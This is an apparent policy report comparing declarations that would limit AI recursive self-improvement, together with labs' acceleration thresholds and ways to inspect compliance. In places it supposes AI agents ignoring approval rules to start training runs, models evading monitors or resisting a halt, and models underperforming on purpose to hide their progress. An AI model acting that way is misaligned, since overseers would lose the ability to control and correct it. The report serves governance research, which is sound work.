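Guterres made his own appeal at the end of the Barbados summit on AI safety on 23 November 2026, but reports differ on how much he asked for. The UN's news service, as republished by allAfrica (2026), reported that he wanted member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

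On the more ambitious reading, governments would finish in November 2027, almost eleven months after the Red Lines deadline. Guterres will not be there to press them, because he leaves office at the end of December 2026. The summit's Call to Action mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. A baseline could include a prohibition, or it could be a minimum standard of testing. He was more specific about lethal autonomous weapons, again urging states to start negotiating a binding instrument. In 2023 he had asked them to conclude one by 2026.

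By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. The Call for Control comes closest to the ministerial statement the organisers hoped for, but its signatories named no prohibitions and launched no negotiations. The General Assembly could still pass a resolution before the year ends, but it would only invite states to start talking.

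If governments adopt red lines in 2027 or later, it will be difficult to tell how much the campaign contributed, because the incidents the Call for Control cites might have led to new rules without it. If negotiators adopted definitions from the campaign's workshops, that would be stronger evidence of its influence.

Supporters of red lines may not need to wait for the US government. The organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and campaigners secured even though the largest military powers refused to join. A similar treaty on AI would cover few frontier developers directly, but its parties could control access to their own markets. Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes in its *Statement* that every country license AI companies now and shut out those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A small country that tried this alone would probably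 lose access to the models without changing how anyone builds them, but developers would find it much harder to give up the EU's market.

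## How have declarations worded limits on recursive self-improvement?

At least six non-binding texts since 2017 contain a clause on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Scientists and campaigners wrote most of them, and the UN's human rights chief wrote one. The earliest clause allows RSI under strict controls. Later ones require human approval, ban certain designs, or hold RSI back until developers can halt it or someone has shown it is safe. Governments have mostly written about loss of control and capability thresholds instead, and neither of the joint appeals signed by groups of governments in autumn 2026 mentions RSI.

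### Asilomar, 2017: a duty to control

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than a hundred AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, where they produced 23 principles. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) calls these one of the first sets of AI principles. Bello works for the institute, but the claim is fair, since the OECD's principles came two years later.

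The organisers chose the principles by elimination. They collected recommendations from existing reports on AI and society, condensed them into a draft list and asked the invitees for comments before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed and reworded the list. The organisers then surveyed the attendees and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported. More than 10% of attendees could therefore block a principle, whereas at the OECD a single government can.

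Principle 22 is in the last part of the list, on longer-term issues. It states that AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity" must be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

The principle requires RSI to be controlled but does not require anyone to stop pursuing it. It does not specify who must apply the measures, what would count as strict or who would check. That probably helped it pass the 90% test. A researcher who thought RSI was a century away and one who expected it within a decade could both agree that it would need strict controls. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, were among those who signed the full list.

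The word "designed" makes the principle narrower than it looks. If a company builds a general coding model and then finds that the model is good at improving its successor, the company can argue that it never designed the model for that purpose.

California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in August 2018 in a resolution, ACR 215, that passed without opposition. Such a resolution records the legislature's opinion, does not go to the governor for signature, and creates no duty for anyone. Because the legislators endorsed the principle on RSI together with much less contentious ones on privacy and shared prosperity, their vote is weak evidence that they cared about RSI. SB 53, the frontier-model law the legislature passed seven years later, includes no duty specific to self-improving systems.

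### Beijing, 2024: human approval

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on five red lines. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

The first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The others concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving the people who design or regulate it.

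The scientists specified that the first red line also covers a system that creates new AI systems at least as capable as itself. A model is more likely to help build its successor than to rewrite itself, and without this addition a developer could have argued that the red line didn't apply because the successor was a different system.

The Beijing statement also dropped Asilomar's test of whether a system was designed to improve itself. Its limit covers any system able to improve itself without permission, however slowly and whatever its developer intended.

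The limit does not apply when a person approves and assists. But the scientists did not specify whose approval counts, and an engineer at the company doing the research would seem to qualify. The clause therefore protects against a system that acts alone much better than against a company that approves everything. It is also unclear how much help counts as "assistance", since an engineer who starts a month-long automated process has assisted in some sense.

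The scientists went well beyond Asilomar on checking compliance. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and regulators in different countries to align their requirements. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules met the common standard. None of this exists yet, but the proposals offer governments an initial outline for enforcing the red line.

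### New Orleans, 2026: a ban on a design

The Future of Life Institute gathered a very different group for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reports that the drafting took several workshops and that the coalition then met in New Orleans to ratify the text. The meeting was in late January, and the institute announced the declaration on 4 March 2026. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who disagree on most of American politics, both endorsed it, as did Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

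*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) has 33 principles. One of them, "No Reckless Architectures", is that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can" replicate themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

Like the Asilomar principle, the declaration's limit applies to design, but its wording is broader. Asilomar's "designed to" refers to a system's purpose, while "designed so that they can" also covers an ability that the designer knowingly left in. The declaration also differs in that a developer could not make a self-improving design acceptable by adding controls. A separate principle requires powerful systems to have an off-switch, but having one does not excuse the design.

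The ban covers only improvement done "autonomously", so it presumably allows a model to help human researchers improve AI. The drafters did not say how much of the work humans must do.

The ban also has no condition for lifting it, whereas companies could develop superintelligence once scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Read literally, the declaration would keep self-improving designs illegal even after superintelligence had become legal. The drafters may have meant this, since they put self-improvement in the same sentence as control of nuclear weapons, but it is at least as likely that nobody compared the two principles closely.

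The clause does not name anyone to enforce it. Another principle requires that, before development begins, independent reviewers with the authority to prohibit a system review any highly autonomous system "where controllability is not obvious". A self-improving system should qualify, but its developer might well say that it was obviously controllable.

The signatories also agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. This wording helps assemble a coalition that runs from Bannon to the teachers' union, but it makes it harder to cite any one signatory as a supporter of a limit on recursive self-improvement. A union leader, for example, may have signed because of the principles on jobs and children.

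Public support for limits on self-improvement is just as hard to measure. A survey on the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, found that 76% of respondents agreed with the clause on reckless designs, but they had to accept or reject limits on all four abilities together. Someone who had never thought about self-improvement could have agreed because they did not want AI to control nuclear weapons.

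### Rome, July 2026: a ban unless developers can monitor and halt

The Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and other experts issued after three days of meetings, has the most carefully worded of these clauses. It states that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems" (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026).

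The clause gives developers and governments separate tasks. A government cannot refuse permission for something it does not know about, so the wording implies that developers should have to notify it before they begin. The Asilomar and Pro-Human clauses do not identify who must act.

This clause has the narrowest trigger of the six because it applies only to a "fully-automated" process. If one researcher still chooses which experiments to run, it arguably does not apply. The condition is also fairly easy to meet. A developer must be able to monitor and halt the system, but the laureates did not specify what to monitor for or when to halt it. A company with good logs and a reliable off-switch could let the process run at any speed.

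A ban limited to recursive self-improvement that the developer cannot stop is easier to agree on than a total ban. A total ban would require agreement that RSI is too dangerous under any conditions, and researchers do not agree on that, but most people can accept that nobody should start a process they cannot stop. However, a system may become better at evading its monitors as it improves, so a developer that could halt it in the first week might be unable to by the tenth. The clause would work better if the developer had to show throughout that it could still stop the process.

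Summaries of the clause can make it sound stricter or looser than it is. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, describes it as a measure to "prevent" recursive self-improvement and then quotes the condition in full. A reader who remembered only the word "prevent" would think the clause was a ban.

The laureates did not name anyone to verify compliance with the clause. Elsewhere in the declaration, they called on governments, companies and international organisations to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible through shared mechanisms, including verification and internal and external evaluations. Those mechanisms could cover RSI. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

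Less than two weeks later, on 29 July, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but did not propose a limit. Clarke calls the request vague. It is still compatible with the Rome clause, because a developer cannot have the means to halt RSI until somebody has built them.

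### Volker Türk's letter, September 2026: a limit until research catches up

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). A week later he put his requests in an open letter to governments and AI developers.

The letter came just after a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic. On 12 September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) reports that Türk welcomed the essay but described voluntary self-regulation as "nowhere near sufficient".

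Two campaign groups cite the letter as a precedent for limiting RSI, but they describe its request slightly differently. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) says Türk wants countries to press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until the research to make it safe has been done. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) says he asked companies to limit it. He wrote to both countries and companies, so both descriptions may be right, but under the first, governments would share the blame if nothing happens.

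Brakel describes this as a limit that lasts until safety is shown. "Limit" is a weak verb, because a company that cut its use of RSI by a tenth would have limited it. The condition for lifting the limit is stronger than the one in Rome, since an off-switch would not be enough. But someone has to decide when the research is finished, and scientists seldom agree that a safety problem is solved. The companies that want to lift the limit would also be doing much of the research.

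Türk was more specific about verification. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI, in *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам* (2026), reports that he wanted states with leading AI companies to ensure independent and technically competent checks of what AI agents can do. The checkers would have access to models, documentation and test environments. He also wanted agreed industry-wide safety standards, with independent monitoring inside companies.

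Reporters paid little attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Global Issues, RAPSI and The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) covered the letter without mentioning RSI, concentrating on existential risk, human rights and the need for governments to act together. A High Commissioner cannot give orders to companies or states, so his influence depends on others repeating his requests. So far, mostly campaigners have repeated the RSI request.

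### The Statement on RSI 2026: a common threshold

Ten days after Türk's letter, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, AI Safety Connect published a statement with CeSIA and The Future Society, two of the groups behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Of the six texts, only this one is mainly about RSI. It asks governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely".

They argue that dealing with AI's other risks takes time, and AI already moves faster than institutions can respond. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would widen that gap. A government worried mainly about manipulation or cyberattacks would therefore have a reason to limit RSI too, even if it doubted that AI could escape human control.

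The paper also recommends that governments set the limit by drawing on the thresholds frontier companies already have for AI that speeds up AI research. Each company now sets, measures and judges its own threshold, and governments would use these to establish a "common, independently verified threshold". This suggestion is practical because companies would find it awkward to call a threshold absurd if they had written something similar themselves.

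One weakness of this approach is that the companies keep changing their thresholds. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced a numerical example in its threshold for accelerated research with a vaguer phrase. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of removing key tripwires for recursive self-improvement that year. Governments would also have to decide what to do when companies' thresholds differ. They would punish the most careful company if they took the strictest threshold and reward the least careful if they took the loosest.

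The statement is the most detailed of the six about who would check compliance. An independent authority would have the power to enforce the rules, and developers would have to show it that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, met safety requirements. Auditors would decide the scope of tests and investigations, and could publish their findings without the company's permission. Governments would need to be able to respond together to a crisis, with "appropriate shutdown mechanisms".

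The statement puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the authority decides when a system is safe enough. This partly answers the question that Türk's condition leaves open, but the authority would still need a standard, which the statement does not contain.

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, including the Future of Life Institute and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was writing about the dangers of self-improving AI in 2008. No government or frontier developer had signed. The declaration called on governments to join the Call for Control, which Norway and Finland had launched three days earlier, and to start negotiating international thresholds immediately.

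Brakel, who directs the Future of Life Institute's policy work, also proposed that countries invest in hardware that could let China and the United States check each other's compliance with a future agreement.

In November some campaigners went further and targeted a single company. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, joined the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and others in a statement condemning Anthropic's activities, especially its pursuit of RSI. Aguirre wrote that Anthropic should stop pursuing RSI immediately and push for binding legislation to make its competitors stop too. The second demand addresses the usual objection that a company stopping alone only hands the lead to a rival.

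### The six clauses side by side

| Text | Form | Who must act | Trigger | What lifts the limit | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22 (2017) | Duty to control | Not specified | A design that could lead to rapid gains in quality or quantity | Nothing; controls always apply | Not specified |
| Beijing statement (2024) | Human approval | Developers, by implication | An ability to copy or improve itself, or to create an equal or better system | A person's approval and assistance, each time | Regulators, with an international audit of their rules |
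| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | Ban on a design | Developers, by implication | A design that allows autonomous self-improvement | Nothing | Independent overseers, if control is "not obvious" |
| Rome Declaration (July 2026) | Ban unless developers can monitor and halt | Organisations and governments | Fully automated RSI | The means to monitor and halt | Not specified in the clause |
| Türk's letter, as Brakel summarises it (14 September 2026) | Limit until safety is shown | Companies, under pressure from countries | Use of RSI | Research that makes it safe | Independent experts, whom host states would provide for |
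| Statement on RSI 2026 (24 September 2026) | Limit until safety is shown | Governments | A common threshold, not yet set | Proof that it "can be done safely" | An independent authority and auditors |

Over time, the clauses have increasingly specified who should act and who should check. This is probably because RSI was a distant possibility in 2017, whereas by the summer of 2026 more than a thousand people in the industry were warning that it might be close. The clauses have not become consistently stricter. The Pro-Human ban of March 2026 is absolute, while the Rome clause of July would allow a fully automated process as long as somebody could watch it and switch it off.

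The six clauses are also weaker evidence of consensus than their number suggests, because their supporters overlap. The Future of Life Institute organised the Asilomar conference, convened the Pro-Human coalition and signed the Statement on RSI. Bengio and Russell supported the Asilomar, Beijing and Pro-Human texts. This overlap is natural, since a small group of people has worked on the problem for a decade. The Beijing statement is probably the best evidence of wider agreement, because Chinese scientists signed it too.

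### What governments have written instead

Governments came closest to a clause on recursive self-improvement in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, when ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including the United States but not China, issued a statement at the Seoul summit. They listed autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" among the ways AI might evade human oversight. The phrase is close to the Beijing scientists' wording, although the ministers may have taken it from elsewhere. They described the risk but did not commit to preventing it.

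The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act lists models copying themselves or training other models among the possible systemic risks. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but imposes no duties, and the operative articles have no rule specific to recursive self-improvement.

The Call for Control of September 2026 raises one of the main worries about recursive self-improvement without naming it. In the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published, the leaders note warnings from scientists and executives that the pace of development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". The capability thresholds in their third request could include one for automated AI research, but governments could just as easily leave it out.

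The Paris Call of November does not name RSI either, but its shutdown promise extends to training and internal use, where RSI would take place. The promise provides the means to halt, which is half of the laureates' condition in the Rome clause. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed in the White House Accord to monitor their models during training and deployment, which partly meets the other half. A company that kept both promises could therefore come close to meeting the full condition without promising anything about RSI itself.

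Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call explains why it omits recursive self-improvement (RSI). Brakel and AI Safety Connect both responded to the Call for Control by asking governments to limit RSI, but neither explains the omission. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

The Call for Control may have used general language about thresholds because its two initiators had about a week to gather signatures. A technical term without an agreed definition would have given every leader's advisers something to query. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because Türk's letter came out a week before the Call, on 14 September, the last day of the summit in Finland where the Call began.

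The interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Paris Call, may also have mattered, since a limit on RSI would have restricted research they consider important. According to Tegmark, Anthropic has told prospective investors that RSI is its "competitive advantage". But Amodei had publicly questioned whether companies should pursue RSI at all, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported his call to slow down. Both companies could probably have accepted a duty as loose as Asilomar's, so their interests cannot fully explain why the text has no clause on RSI.

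The United States signed neither text, which weakens American opposition as an explanation. But the Call for Control invites other leaders to endorse it, so the drafters may still have wanted to leave room for the United States to join later.

Some supporters of a limit on recursive self-improvement were willing to sign a declaration without one. Less than seven weeks after asking governments to limit it, AI Safety Connect appeared on the Canadian government's list of Paris Call signatories.

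## What would a clause on recursive self-improvement forbid, and could it be checked?

The clauses on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would forbid little of what AI companies say they do today. They differ most on a practice that no company has announced, in which AI agents build their own successors without asking permission while people keep the means to stop them. An inspector could check some of the conditions fairly easily, such as whether a developer can halt a training run, but would find it much harder to check whether the person who approved the run understood it.

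### Five test cases

These invented cases run roughly from the most human control to the least:

- **AI-written code:** A model writes most of a laboratory's code, while engineers decide what to build and review the results.
- **Settings search:** A program tries thousands of combinations of training settings overnight, such as how quickly a model adjusts to new data, and keeps the best. Researchers have used such programs for well over a decade.
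- **Approved successor:** AI agents design and train a new model, but a person approves each training run before it starts.
- **Stoppable loop:** The agents do the same work without asking, and each new model takes over the job of building the next. Staff can monitor the process and halt it.
- **Unstoppable loop:** The agents do the same, but nobody has a working means to monitor and halt them.

On the most natural reading, the six clauses treat them as follows:

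| Text | AI-written code | Settings search | Approved successor | Stoppable loop | Unstoppable loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed under strict controls | Allowed under strict controls | Forbidden |
| Beijing (2024) | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if the agents cannot skip approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pro-Human (March 2026) | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if the agents cannot skip approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
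| Rome (July 2026) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Türk's letter (September 2026) | Unclear | Probably allowed | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Statement on RSI (September 2026) | Depends on the threshold | Probably allowed | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Forbidden, since nobody could show it was safe |

Settings search is the easiest case in practice, but it shows the danger of reading the clauses too literally. The Beijing scientists' clause covers the creation of new systems at least as capable as the one that made them. A search program can do little except search, so nearly any model it produces is more capable than it is. The clause allows the program only because a researcher starts it, which should count as approval and assistance.

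Whether the clause forbids an approved successor depends on how the laboratory enforces approval. Under the Beijing wording, no system should be *able* to improve itself without permission. If the only safeguard is a company rule telling agents to ask first, an agent could ignore the rule and start a training run, so the system already has the forbidden ability. To comply, the laboratory would need a technical lock, such as a key that only a person holds.

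The Rome clause has the opposite weakness, because a run that a human has approved even once is no longer "fully-automated" and so falls outside it. Without breaching either text, a laboratory could approve a run that it could not stop partway through. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call would close that gap for the companies that signed it.

The two texts differ most on the stoppable loop, which the Rome wording allows and the Beijing wording forbids. Suppose the agents finish a design at three in the morning. Under the Beijing rule, they must wait until somebody comes to work and approves it. Under the Rome rule, they can start training at once, and whoever arrives at nine can stop them.

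The case for requiring permission is that a veto works only if somebody notices the problem in time. The case for a veto is that approval can become a formality, and a tested off-switch is more useful than a signature from someone who approves 50 runs a day. Approval also takes up a larger share of the time as the agents get faster. If a round of research takes 20 hours, a four-hour review adds a fifth to the total. If the agents cut the round to two hours, the same review triples the total. Companies would therefore be most tempted to drop approval when the loop was fastest, although approval would also matter most then.

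A developer could try to get around the Beijing rule by approving the whole loop once at the start, because the scientists did not specify how long an approval lasts. A drafter could prevent this by requiring a person to approve each training run above a certain size. Adding the Rome condition would require the developer to have a working means to stop as well.

### Where current practice falls

AI-written code is already normal. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 90%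 of it by November.

These figures are a poor measure of control, because an engineer who chooses the task and checks the result is still in charge. A better measure is how much work AI does without close supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its work is at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

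That quarter of the work goes beyond AI-written code and comes closer to the approved successor, but it does not show agents deciding for themselves when to train a new model. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. This ratio does not show who makes the decisions, and an agent's workday may achieve less than a person's. OpenAI does report using agents in training, evaluating and securing future models.

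Google gave a more cautious picture in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even where AI had taken over some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12% are not evidence of a self-improvement loop, since an agent can fix a bug by itself without training anything.

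The next month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By RSI he meant AI that helps people design, train and debug the next models. He did not claim that the loop runs on its own, and he said that humans would keep oversight (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

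Both statements could be true, because AI can help with many steps while slow experiments or a shortage of chips hold back the whole process. But they have different implications for how a rule that limited "the use of RSI" would affect Google. Kavukcuoglu's interview suggests that the company uses RSI heavily, while the October safety report suggests that there is little to limit.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks,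 and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

AI agents are much less impressive when they have to make a discovery alone. Epoch AI, a research group, asked recent frontier models to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, so agents may do better on others.

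The two results are consistent if AI speeds up research mainly by doing the work needed to pursue people's ideas. But if progress can double while agents are still poor at independent discovery, the Rome clause, which covers only *full* automation, may not apply until much of the acceleration has already happened.

Anthropic has also adopted a restriction unlike any in the clauses. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Nobody has to approve anything or prove that they can halt anything. Because the wait is the same length each round, it matters more as the rounds get shorter. It would take up about 12% of the cycle if a new model arrived every four months, and nearly half if one arrived every month. Researchers could presumably keep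 using the previous model in the meantime.

On this evidence, all three companies are somewhere between AI-written code and the approved successor. None has said that it runs a loop without approval, whether or not the loop could be stopped.

### The companies' own thresholds

The organisers of the Statement on RSI want governments to build a common threshold out of the ones companies already have. The companies' thresholds measure quite different things:

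| Company and version | What triggers it | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic; METR has reviewed one of its risk reports | Risk reporting, with no promise to pause regardless of rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model that helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Stronger security |
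| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI use that has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Google's internal councils | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
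| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | A model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | The same | Stricter security, and the same review |

If AI tripled the speed of a company's progress, the speedup would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Google could decide either way whether its own threshold had been met, because it has not put a number on "substantially". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research as one of four areas of risk in its framework, and the company promises to detect when a model reaches a critical level, which is difficult without a number. OpenAI's "Critical" level is the only one in the table that commits a company to halt.

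Even a precise number can mislead if readers misunderstand what it measures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a doubling of progress might require AI to make researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation. Her argument has four steps:

1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve at more than twice their old rate for total progress to double. If methods had supplied half of earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. If they had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough.
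2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement depends on the square root of each. Making methods improve two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much work.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work.
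4. That brings the estimate to roughly ten, with wide uncertainty. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the gain at about 12.

The estimate depends heavily on the second step. The more computing power matters relative to researchers' work, the larger the required gain. The distinction between progress and productivity is still useful to a drafter. A laboratory could reach a twofold threshold for progress and a tenfold threshold for productivity on the same day, but it would have crossed a twofold threshold for productivity much earlier.

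Anthropic's own threshold has already led to a dispute over who should judge whether it has been crossed. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR used one of the leading indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

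In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

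The uncertainty around the 1.97 figure matters more than the argument over it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the acceleration as about 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range includes values on both sides of a limit of two, a developer could not prove that it was below the limit, and a regulator could not prove that the developer was above it. A drafter who sets a numerical limit therefore also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The Statement on RSI places it on developers.

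### Is there anything definite to regulate?

Critics object that nobody can enforce a limit on something that has no agreed definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a proposed US federal framework. Recursive self-improvement has no agreed evaluation method, and under the proposal a government centre would develop one later with the companies it would be measuring. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a more basic disagreement, in which some observers see AI's growing role in research as a path to full automation and others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

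A regulator can leave "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) undefined and regulate events that it can observe. For example, it could require a named person to approve any training run that AI agents designed and that uses more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not anyone calls the process RSI. This rule would miss improvements that need no large training run, such as better software for using an existing model, but it would cover the training of new frontier models.

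An independently verified threshold would help with the remaining uncertainty. METR's investigation shows that a small outside team can produce a useful estimate of acceleration in less than three months. It also shows how much judgement such an estimate requires, so a regulator would need to fix the index, the starting period and the treatment of doubtful results before measuring. Otherwise a company could argue for whichever method gave the lowest figure.

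### Can outsiders see what happens inside?

A company can improve its models for months without releasing anything, and the public sees only what it chooses to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was unusually well informed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That aim is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions.

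Secrecy is a strong objection to declarations, whose signatories usually report on themselves. It is weaker against inspection, because an inspector can see confidential evidence without publishing it. Brakel notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed on-site inspectors in September. With that access, an inspector could test the conditions in the clauses in different ways:

| Condition | A possible check | What it would miss |
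|---|---|---|
| A person approves each run | Compare signed approvals with the computers' own logs of when runs began | Whether the person understood what they approved |
| The developer can halt the system | Order a stop without warning and time it | Whether a more capable model would resist |
| The developer can monitor the system | Plant a known fault and see whether staff find it | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
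| AI does not improve itself autonomously | Look for steps at which no person made a decision | People whose decisions only repeat the AI's advice |
| Progress stays below a speed limit | Test successive internal models in the same way | Models that the company hides, or that underperform on purpose |

An advantage of the Rome wording is that the halt is the easiest condition to check, because an inspector can see whether the developer stops the run within the agreed time. But the inspector would have to repeat the test with each new model. Approval is almost as easy to document, but it can much more easily become an empty routine. An inspector could at least check how long each reviewer took, since nobody can read through a hundred runs in an hour.

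The hardest case to check is a company that hides an entire project. Frontier training needs so many chips and so much electricity that a whole data centre would be difficult to hide, but the company could misreport what the chips were doing. Whistleblowers or verification built into the hardware might reveal this.

### Rivals who do not sign

The usual objection to stopping alone is that less careful rivals would take the lead. This objection also applies between countries, since an American law would not stop a Chinese laboratory.

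Supporters of a limit answer that it should bind the rivals too, and that preparation for such an agreement can begin before anyone accepts a limit. In a report on July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement, the Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together.

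Brakel wants governments to fund hardware verification, which would use chips, or devices attached to them, to confirm what a data centre is doing. For example, a chip might keep a tamper-resistant record of how much computing it had done and when. Inspectors could compare those records with the training runs a developer had declared, without seeing the model. Each side could gain some confidence in the other without handing over trade secrets.

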